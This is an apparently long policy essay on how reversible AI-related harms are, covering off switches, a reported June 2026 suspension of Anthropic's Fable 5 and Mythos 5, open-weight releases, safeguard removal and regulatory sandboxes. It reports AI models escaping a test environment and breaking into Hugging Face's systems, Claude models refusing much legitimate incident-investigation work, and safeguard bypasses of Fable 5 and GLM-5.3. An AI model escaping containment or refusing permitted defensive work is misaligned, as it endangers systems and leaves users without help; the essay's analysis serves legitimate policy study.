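For example, a welfare agency can switch off an AI system that decides who is eligible for benefits. Nobody else holds a copy that matters, although other departments may have acted on the system's decisions. Detection is slow because claimants who are refused seldom know whether the refusal was a mistake. If the system wrongly refuses 2,000 people a month and the agency takes six months to notice, the agency will owe money to 12,000 people. A government can pay that, with interest. But if one in twenty of them lost their home in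 the meantime, back payments will not repair the harm to those 600 households.

The agency can design the system so that its mistakes are easier to undo. If the agency keeps paying existing claimants until a person has reviewed the software's decision, most mistakes become overpayments. New claimants would need an emergency payment for the same reason. The system could start on the experimental track if it had those protections. Otherwise, its power to refuse benefits should require prior approval.

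A companion chatbot, which users treat as a friend or partner, can also be switched off, but doing so becomes more harmful over time. Verbruggen measures how revocable an action is by the cost of revoking it, which changes over time. In the first week, few users would miss the chatbot. After two years some may depend on it, and a sudden shutdown could hurt the people the regulator wants to protect. Harm is also difficult to detect, since the developer sees the conversations but not the rest of the user's life. Someone who spends a thousand evenings with a chatbot instead of friends may end up without friends, even though no single evening does harm.

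The worst plausible harm from the companion chatbot is a suicide, which is irreversible. Taken literally, the rule therefore requires prior approval for the companion chatbot and for every general chatbot that people might consult in despair. The threshold determines how likely a death must be before it counts. The test itself shows that the developer should phase out a companion gradually when safety allows, and that a trial should be short enough that users don't become dependent.

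The third system is an AI agent that can change settings and run commands on a water company's computers. Its operator can cut off its access in seconds, but the agent may have issued hundreds of commands by then. Engineers can easily undo some of these by restoring last night's settings from a backup, provided that the agent could not alter the backup as well. Others are harder to undo, such as a command that overdoses the water with a chemical before people drink it. It therefore makes sense to classify each command separately. The agent could read data and make changes that engineers have shown they can undo without approval, but it would need approval for commands with no tested means of undoing them, including those that rely on an untested backup.

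### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, there was an unplanned test of the off switch for a hosted frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the general public and had strong safeguards, including automated filters that block requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

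Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models remained available.

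The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it had produced code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, linked the bypass to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the researchers had obtained only routine defensive work, and that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

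The legal basis was export control. The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice, effective immediately, that a particular company needs a licence to export something. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries (15 C.F.R. § 744.22) and a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described the order as the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

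It is doubtful whether those powers cover a hosted model. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But a "release" has usually meant handing something over, such as source code, and a person who uses Fable 5 receives only answers. The Harvard essay calls it a stretch to treat that as a release. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, since some answers might themselves count as controlled technology, but noted that export controls had not traditionally applied to foreigners' remote use of American software. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June. American export law thus applied most clearly to weights, which nobody can recall after a release, and less clearly to access that the developer can end at any time. A two-track scheme that relies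 on off switches needs an explicit power to order their use.

It also needs a procedure for ending a suspension. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked the Commerce Department what criteria it would use to restore access, how long that would take and who would decide (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

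The government lifted the restrictions in stages. A letter of 26 June allowed listed organizations to use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though the filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If the filter had been ready on 12 June, Anthropic could have disabled that one behaviour and kept both models available.

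The off switch worked within hours, and the government and Anthropic were able to reverse the suspension, but neither could undo everything that had happened in between.

Fable 5 had been open to the public for three days, and users kept the answers they had received. An article in Just Security makes the general point that a foreign adversary can benefit from a model's answers without obtaining its weights. An attacker who had used the bypass to find a flaw in a bank's software would still have known about the flaw after 12 June. There is no public evidence that this happened, and Anthropic said in its statement that nobody had shown it a bypass that led to a harmful result. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate such attempts. A developer who had published the weights would have had no such records to search.

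The suspension caused losses of its own, and restoring the model did not make up for the two and a half weeks defenders had gone without it. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products faced interruptions, whatever the nationality of their staff. Stan (2026) reported in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that about 100 cybersecurity leaders demanded that the government reverse the ban, arguing that it disarmed defenders. CEPA, a Washington think tank, made the same complaint and added that there had been no warning or transition period.

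Some of the damage may last longer. Writers in Lawfare argued that the United States had lost the trust of AI users around the world because of the episode and would struggle to regain it. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as free of the risk of export controls, and the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. Both companies have products to sell, so their statements are weak evidence of what customers will do. But if customers follow that advice, heavy use of the off switch will move them to models that cannot be switched off.

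On the five questions, the hosted frontier model does well on control and fairly well on copies. Detection took three days at most, but only because a friendly researcher found the bypass and reported it, which an attacker would not have done. The model does worst on repair, because a serious attack on power grids or banks could cost more than any developer could pay. The test therefore supports letting help with writing, research and ordinary programming start on the experimental track, while requiring approval for unrestricted help with hacking. Anthropic had made a similar division when it separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, and the dispute was about whether the filters enforced it.

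After the suspension, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a common scale for judging such bypasses. Two of its four criteria measure what an attacker gains, based on how far the bypass goes beyond existing tools and how many kinds of attack it helps with. The other two measure how soon it could become a real problem, based on how much effort it takes to turn the bypass into an attack and how easily others could find it. The scale would help an examiner answer the third question, and its first criterion addresses the point on which Anthropic and the government disagreed most. The government could still reject a company's score, but it would need its own tests to do so.

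### When someone steals a hosted model's weights

All these answers assume that the weights stay on the developer's servers. If someone steals them, the developer can switch off its own service but not the thief's copy. The stolen copy may also lack safeguards, because Fable 5's filters are separate systems that check requests and answers, and a thief who took only the main model wouldn't have them. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share that model, stealing either could give the thief something close to Mythos 5.

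A thief may keep the file private, so there might be one copy instead of the thousands that would follow publication. But secrecy also makes the theft harder to detect, and the developer cannot count the copies or know what anyone does with them. Compensation is unlikely, because the thief may be a foreign government.

The classification of a hosted model therefore depends on how well the developer guards it. If the chance of theft is 2 per cent a year and the developer keeps the model for three years, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 per cent. If a stolen copy would be dangerous, the examiner should treat hosting the model as carrying about a 6 per cent chance of an irreversible release. The developer can reduce that chance by improving security or deleting weights it no longer needs, but neither step can undo a theft that has already happened.

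## How irreversible a weight release is

A regulator has a chance to intervene before a developer publishes a model's weights because the developer, unlike a thief, acts openly. Whether the regulator should intervene depends on how permanent publication is and whether similar models are about to become public anyway.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A release usually starts with an upload to a public repository such as Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Each download is a complete working copy. People then post copies elsewhere, as someone did with Microsoft's speech model the day before Microsoft removed it, so deleting the original upload removes only one source.

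Users also modify their copies by training the weights further, compressing them to fit smaller machines or merging them with other models. Each result is a new file that a search for the original may miss. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face offers thousands of versions from which someone has deliberately removed every safeguard. Hundreds of them derive from gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025.

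After a developer releases a model's weights, it can't ban people who abuse the model, because nobody keeps a list of users. A repository's operator can count downloads but can't see what people do on their own computers or whom they pass the weights to. A licence can forbid some uses, but enforcing it requires somebody to discover the breach and find the culprit. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people in China used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibits.

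The developer also cannot push a repair to weights that people have already downloaded. When OpenAI restored the older GPT-4o, all its users got that version whether they wanted it or not. But a developer that finds a fault in published weights can only publish a better version and hope people switch, and anyone who likes the fault will keep the old one.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these losses of control are permanent. AISI also notes that users benefit because they can build on a model that its provider cannot change or discontinue, an assurance Fable 5's customers did not have in June.

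### Making safeguards harder to remove

Published weights, like stolen ones, come without the developer's separate filters. The model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove it with further training, often easily. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting the model for another purpose, and standard tests often failed to show the damage.

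A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of such text over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this, whereas safeguards added after training had seldom survived more than a few dozen steps. Filtering outperformed those safeguards by more than a factor of ten, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found with a search tool.

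Filtering depends on labelling the dangerous text correctly, which is expensive and error-prone over trillions of words. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead steered a model's knowledge of a chosen subject into specific parameters during training, then deleted those parameters. They did this with biology in a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard method of making a trained model "unlearn" a subject.

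It isn't clear how well these results apply to the models that worry regulators. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August 2026, has 753 billion parameters, about 109 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Hacking may also be harder to filter out than biology, because it draws on ordinary programming skill. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai set out to improve the model's ability to find software flaws, but also unintentionally more than doubled its ability to exploit them.

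An examiner who receives an application to publish weights should therefore treat a safeguard as increasing the resources an attacker needs. The useful evidence is how much computing, data and expertise a competent team needed to restore the dangerous ability, compared with what the attackers of concern have.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Even a permanent release may make little difference if other developers will soon publish an equally good model. Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

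AISI's July 2026 estimate concerns hacking. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In tests on simulated corporate networks, including a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI's US government counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the same model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it resembled a closed model from February in hacking but one from the previous December overall.

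In May, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used an index combining many tests to estimate that open-weight models had trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January. In October, Barry used a separate index of hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found a longer lag for GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model on that index. Raschka (2026) made the most recent estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by looking up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score on a general index.

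| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking, long attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
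| Raschka, December | General | Amazon Ergo (US) | 175 days at release, 177 days by 3 December |

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones disagree partly because they are made at different times. The lag is shortest just after a major open-weight release and grows until the next one. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, it matched a closed model that was 64 days old. By 3 December nobody had released a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

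The estimated lag also depends on the test. AISI regards its simulated networks as weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also didn't tune its set-up to get the most out of the open models, so it may have slightly overstated their lag. Developers can also train a model with well-known tests in mind, which makes it look closer to the frontier than it is. A few estimates fall outside the range in the table, including the historical lag of 6 to 18 months given in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*.

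The gap between open and closed models can be much wider for one dangerous skill than it is on average, and it can then shrink quickly. In July AISI and CAISI jointly tested whether Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could exploit 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser fully enough to run any code the attacker chose. Kimi K3 never succeeded, whereas the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20 successes. A month later GLM-5.3 scored 54 per cent on the same benchmark in Z.ai's own tests, against 32 per cent for Kimi K3 and 78 per cent for Mythos 5. An authority relying on the July result would have had outdated information by the middle of August.

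All these figures describe the past, but a regulator wants to know how long open-weight models will take to match *today's* best closed model, which nobody can measure until one does. AISI warned in July that its estimate might not hold for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model from April, which was much better at hacking than earlier models. On 29 September, less than six months after Mythos Preview appeared, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. GLM-5.3 was still well behind Anthropic's best model on the Chrome test.

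### What an approval requirement buys

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model as capable as the best closed model, and others will publish the weights of a comparable model in five months. If an authority refuses permission, even permanently, it delays public access to that capability by only five months.

Blocking an open release would often achieve less than the lag behind closed models suggests. When Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for almost four weeks and had a higher score on Raschka's index. Blocking Ergo would not have kept any general capability from anyone, though it might have mattered if Ergo were better at something dangerous that the index doesn't measure. The relevant interval for an approval decision is the time between the proposed release and the next comparable *open* release. The lag behind closed models is a good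 estimate of that interval only for a developer that wants to publish at the frontier.

The interval would be longer if every developer needed approval, because it depends on somebody choosing to publish. But a national authority can't bind companies abroad, and most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

Even a small chance of a rival release can reverse the result of the earlier worked example, in which waiting was worth 9 and immediate publication 8. Suppose there is a probability *r* that a rival publishes an equivalent model at the start of the second period, whatever the authority decides. If that happens, the developer's own weights add no further benefit or harm. Publishing at once is then worth 10 − 2(1 − *r*), and waiting is worth 9(1 − *r*). Publishing is better if *r* exceeds 1/11, or about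 9 per cent.

### Marginal risk

That calculation is a version of the marginal risk argument. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that the danger of an open model should count only to the extent that it adds to the danger from closed models and older tools such as web search. For example, withholding a model's weights does not protect people from a poison if a search engine gives the same instructions for making it.

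OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss. Before releasing the model, OpenAI trained it to perform malicious tasks to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. The company concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than other existing models, open or closed, and published the weights. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard changes with every release and that nobody outside the company oversaw the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without any comparable evaluation.

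The moving standard is a serious problem for a two-track scheme. If each of ten releases is only 10 per cent more dangerous than the last, each may be accepted as a small added risk, but the tenth is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the model before the first. An authority can avoid this by comparing every application with the models available on a fixed date as well as with those currently on the market, as it would for any series of small steps.

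A closed model may be as capable as an open one, but its safeguards may block harmful requests or report the user, and its developer can shut it off. It is therefore fairer to compare the open model's capability with what an attacker could get from the closed model despite those safeguards. Comparing raw capability would ignore the difference that publication makes.

Marginal risk is still the right measure of what one decision changes, but using it means that strictness is most valuable for the first developer to publish a dangerous capability. The second developer has a much better case for permission to publish it.

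### The dispute of July 2026

These arguments became urgent in Washington when Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation.

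On 24 July, technology companies including Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon published an open letter against restrictions on open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. They argue that open weights let small firms, universities and public bodies use advanced AI cheaply, keep a few suppliers from dominating the market and leave customers in control of their own data. They concede that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers will use, and that a large community of outside researchers will find and repair weaknesses that a closed company might miss. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

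Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had not signed. In a reply of 27 July, which Anthropic published, he denied ever seeking a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not hinder criminals, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead proposed compulsory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might let someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, whereas defending against one would take years.

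The Brookings commentary *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (10 August 2026) sides with the signatories, citing a July incident in which two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first asked Claude models to help it investigate, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analysing an attack from launching one. Hugging Face made progress only with a version of GLM-5.2. The commentary argues that safeguards on closed models can themselves create security problems, and that other countries would take the lead in open models if rules penalized them.

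Everyone in this exchange has an interest to protect. Anthropic earns its money from closed models, and the signatories include companies that sell the chips and servers that run open models. All of them oppose a general ban. They disagree about whether the government should require developers to show that a capable model is safe before publishing it, or act only after harm occurs.

Amodei has the better argument on that question for dangerous models. Waiting for demonstrated harm means correcting problems after the fact, which works badly here for the reason the signatories themselves concede about control. Outside researchers can find a weakness in published weights, but nobody can install the fix on other people's copies. The signatories' worry about premature restriction is reasonable for models with no dangerous capability, and Amodei would exempt less capable models from testing anyway.

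The Hugging Face case shows that defenders need capable models that won't refuse their requests. A hosted model with fewer safeguards, available only to verified defenders, could also have helped. But Hugging Face would have needed to arrange access before the attack and send sensitive evidence about its systems to another company. GLM-5.2 was available immediately, and Hugging Face could run it privately.

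Amodei's proposal also has a gap. He acknowledges that compulsory testing would work only if it were global, so China would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because China shares the interest in preventing an attack. To address the same gap, Hedlin suggests that the United States spend tens of billions of dollars rewarding developers who make open models that are both capable and safer. That would give users an alternative to the more dangerous models, though an attacker would have no reason to choose it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), updated in September by another signatory of the letter, records that Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

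### Using the delay to prepare

Even if a dangerous capability is bound to spread, the months before it does are useful. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, called this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). The first model with a new capability is expensive to build and few people can use it, but the cost of matching it soon falls. Toner argued that trying to stop the spread permanently would require intrusive control over computing, and that governments should use the interval to make society less vulnerable.

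Project Glasswing is the clearest trial of the idea so far. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders who received Mythos Preview used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A few months can therefore be productive, but the flaws still have to be repaired. If maintainers could repair 1,000 a month, half of the 10,000 would remain unrepaired after five months, and an attacker with a comparable open model could start looking for them.

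Patches can even help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied Firefox security patches that were already public in the browser's source code but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who use a buffer to write more patches also have to deliver them faster.

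A buffer's usefulness depends on how long the defence takes. A bank can stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity within weeks of learning that software can imitate it. Vaccines and protective equipment take much longer, so on Amodei's estimate a lag of four to seven months would cover only a small part of the work. Delay also achieves little if nobody uses it to prepare. An authority that withholds permission to gain time should name the defences it is waiting for, who will build them and when it will reconsider.

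### What anyone can do after release

Once weights are public, the authority can still make them less convenient to use. Repositories can remove a dangerous model and its known derivatives. This deters casual users, who may not look further, but does little against someone who already has a copy or will search for a mirror.

Computing providers are a better place to intervene for the largest models. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3's weights would fill about 750 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary home computer has, so many users will rent servers or pay a company to run the model for them. Those companies can check who their customers are, monitor for attacks and refuse to host the most harmful modified versions. A government or a large criminal group may own enough hardware to run the model without them.

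This remedy also weakens with time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics processors match frontier performance within a year. Price is not much of a barrier either. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, compared with about $85 for the closed models they matched.

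The third possibility is to protect whatever the model might help someone attack. Software companies can patch their products, and firms that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. Özcan and colleagues recommend strengthening this screening. These measures work against every copy of the model, including stolen and foreign ones, and are the only remedies here that don't require finding the person misusing it.

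### Release in stages

A developer can widen access to a model in stages. It can admit selected users to a hosted model, then open the hosted model to everyone, then let customers train their own variants on its servers, and publish the weights last. Until it publishes the weights, it can still withdraw the model. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages as early as 2019.

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it held back the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

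The delay shows that an open-weight developer under competitive pressure will accept some staging, but two weeks was too short to achieve much. Fasano and colleagues later used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. A stage is useful only if its results can change the next decision, so the developer or the authority should say in advance which findings would stop publication. The stage should also include tests on weights altered as an attacker would alter them, because partners using a hosted version see the model with its safeguards in place.

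An intermediate step is to give the weights only to verified users for approved purposes, which Özcan and colleagues suggest for high-stakes fields. A hospital or laboratory could then run the model privately, but the release is much harder to reverse than it looks. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on an internet forum. If 50 organizations hold a file and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. If a public copy would be dangerous, an authority should put this kind of release on the approval track too, and approve only as many recipients as the purpose needs.

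## Running the experimental track

A developer that releases a model in stages decides for itself whether the results of one stage are bad enough to cancel the next. A regulatory sandbox gives that decision to an authority, which usually excuses the developer from some rules in return. The terms of the trial determine whether harm stays recoverable, and they vary widely between schemes.

### The schemes and where they stand

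The European Union's AI Act provides for two kinds of trial. Under Article 57, each member state must make a sandbox available, in which a provider develops and tests a system for a limited time under an agreed plan before putting it on the market. Article 60 covers tests of high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. Amendments in force since 27 July moved the deadline for national sandboxes from August 2026 to 2 August 2027, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026). They also allow the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to run a sandbox at Union level. Spain started early and chose 12 systems for a pilot in 2025, but much of the European structure is not yet operating.

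The amendments also postponed the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament. A firm that enters a new sandbox on the last permitted date will therefore do so four months before those duties apply. During those months, the authority's advice will probably help it more than any exemption.

So far, Britain offers firms only advice. The UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*, published on 8 June 2026, announced a lab in which four regulators help firms understand existing law. Legal requirements stay the same, and taking part does not count as approval. A lab with the power to relax rules needs an Act of Parliament. The government intends to provide that power through its Regulating for Growth Bill, according to the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *King's Speech 2026 briefing* (2026).

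Utah has made agreements with individual AI companies under a 2024 law, and a Texas law that took effect in January 2026 created a similar programme. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would take Utah's approach to the federal level, according to the Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development*.

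| Scheme | What the authority relaxes | Longest trial |
|---|---|---|
| EU sandbox (Article 57) | Fines under the AI Act, for participants who follow the plan in good faith | Set in each plan |
| EU real-world testing (Article 60) | The ban on using a high-risk system before it meets the full rules | 6 months, plus 6 |
| UK advisory lab | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Utah | State rules and penalties named in the agreement | 12 months, plus 12 |
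| Texas | State rules named in the approval, but not the AI law's own prohibitions | 36 months, with extensions for good cause |
| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Almost any federal regulation, but no statute | 2 years, plus 4 renewals of 2 years |

The SANDBOX Act has little chance of passing as written. AIP's tracking page, *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act* (2025), lists no co-sponsors and no action after the bill's introduction. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Cruz will then lose the chair of the committee that handles it, because the Democrats won majorities in both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But the idea has spread to other bills. In September a coalition of advocacy groups opposed "AI Innovation Labs" in the CLARITY Act, a financial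 bill (Center for Democracy and Technology, *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI*, 2026). Cruz's text is worth examining because it spells out almost every step of a trial, including several that would make harm harder to undo.

### Whom to admit

An applicant under the SANDBOX Act would have to name the rules it wants waived, describe the foreseeable risks and explain why the benefits outweigh them, but would not have to say whether the harm could be undone. The bill's definitions, reproduced in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), also leave out much of what a two-track scheme should cover. A health and safety risk is one "likely to cause" death, injury or a substantial effect on health, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone might not count. Economic damage means tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets, so losing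 a house because software wrongly refused a mortgage would not count.

A better admission test would require applicants to provide the finding described earlier on how long repair takes, what it costs and who pays. The authority would refuse applicants who could not do so, and would send activities with serious irreversible harms to the approval track. Utah's law comes closer to this than Cruz's bill because it requires applicants to show that they have the money to meet their obligations during the trial and an effective plan for monitoring risks.

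Critics have objected most to how the bill treats an agency that doesn't respond to a waiver request. The agency would have 90 days to decide, with one 30-day extension. If it missed the deadline, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would presume that the agency had no objection. Public Citizen, a consumer group, calls this an automatic waiver. That is slightly too strong, because the bill provides only that OSTP "may proceed", and elsewhere it makes waivers depend on a written agreement that the agency head must also sign. The bill doesn't specify what happens if the agency head refuses.

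Article 60 of the EU AI Act has a similar rule with a shorter deadline. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the test plan is approved, unless national law excludes tacit approval. This stops an overworked agency from blocking harmless trials by failing to respond. But it is safe only if someone has already established that the harms are recoverable, because a plan can be approved without anyone at the agency reviewing it.

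If an agency refused a waiver under the SANDBOX Act, the applicant could appeal to OSTP, which could overrule the agency if it found that the applicant had dealt with the agency's concerns. OSTP could also apply for waivers itself and, as Kraus (2026) points out in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, decide its own appeal if the agency refused.

### Which rules to relax

Some rules exist because lawmakers did not imagine the technology. Kraus gives the example of transport regulations that assume a human driver. An authority can waive the rear-view mirror requirement for a driverless car without making any injury harder to repair, but waiving the braking standard could kill someone.

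Rules that help people notice harm are easier to overlook. The US Chamber of Commerce wants the government to relax the rule that lenders must explain credit refusals, because some AI models are hard to explain. A wrongly refused borrower can often recover if the lender corrects the mistake quickly. But without an explanation, the borrower may never find out about the mistake, and the trial will produce fewer complaints and look safer than it is. An authority that waives such a rule should replace it with another way to find mistakes, such as having people decide a random sample of the refused applications again.

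The authority should also be wary of waiving prior-approval requirements, since a waiver can move an activity to the experimental track without anyone classifying it. In *Testing the Future of AI*, the law firm Manatt reads the SANDBOX Act as allowing waivers of approval requirements at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States. Waivers would leave statutes in force, so their reach would depend on whether a requirement comes from Congress or from the FDA's own regulations.

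### How many users, and for how long

A cap on the number of users limits the harm a trial can do, and the authority can calculate the cap from the money available to compensate them. If each user could lose €2,000 and the participant has €1 million in assets and insurance, the participant can fully compensate 500 users. A participant that wants to run a larger trial should buy more insurance.

But a small trial may miss the harm. If a system seriously harms one user in 1,000, a trial with 500 users has only about a 39 per cent chance of harming anyone. The authority needs about 3,000 users for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a case, and the participant then needs €6 million of cover. Even if all 3,000 users come through unharmed, the true rate could still be close to one in 1,000, and at that rate a launch to a million people would seriously harm about 1,000 of them.

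An authority can ease some of this conflict by raising the cap in steps. Utah took this approach in its agreement with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions for common medicines. Under the terms announced in January 2026, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software acts alone in that class. The programme excludes some riskier medicines, including those for pain and attention deficit disorder. Doctors can catch a wrong dose before the pharmacy supplies it, so the early part of the trial reveals mistakes without exposing patients to many of them. But 250 checks could easily miss a fault that affects one prescription in 1,000, so doctors should keep checking a sample afterwards.

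The SANDBOX Act refers to providing products "on a limited basis" but sets no maximum number of users. Its time limit is also weak. A two-year waiver could be renewed four times, for a total of ten years, and OSTP would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement. By then, customers may depend on the product and competitors may have copied it, so ending the trial could be as disruptive as banning an established business.

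Whatever the cap, the participant should keep the model on servers it controls. A cap of 3,000 users doesn't limit access if one of them can share the weights with others.

### Monitoring and the power to stop

The SANDBOX Act, as published by the US Congress, would require participants to report an incident within 72 hours of when it occurs. A company that discovered the harm on the fourth day would already be late, which gives it a reason to keep quiet. A deadline that ran from discovery, together with a separate duty to look for harm, would produce more honest reports. Participants would also submit three routine reports, the first 40 days after the start, the second just after the midpoint, and the third a month before the end. In a two-year trial, nearly a year would pass between the first report and the second.

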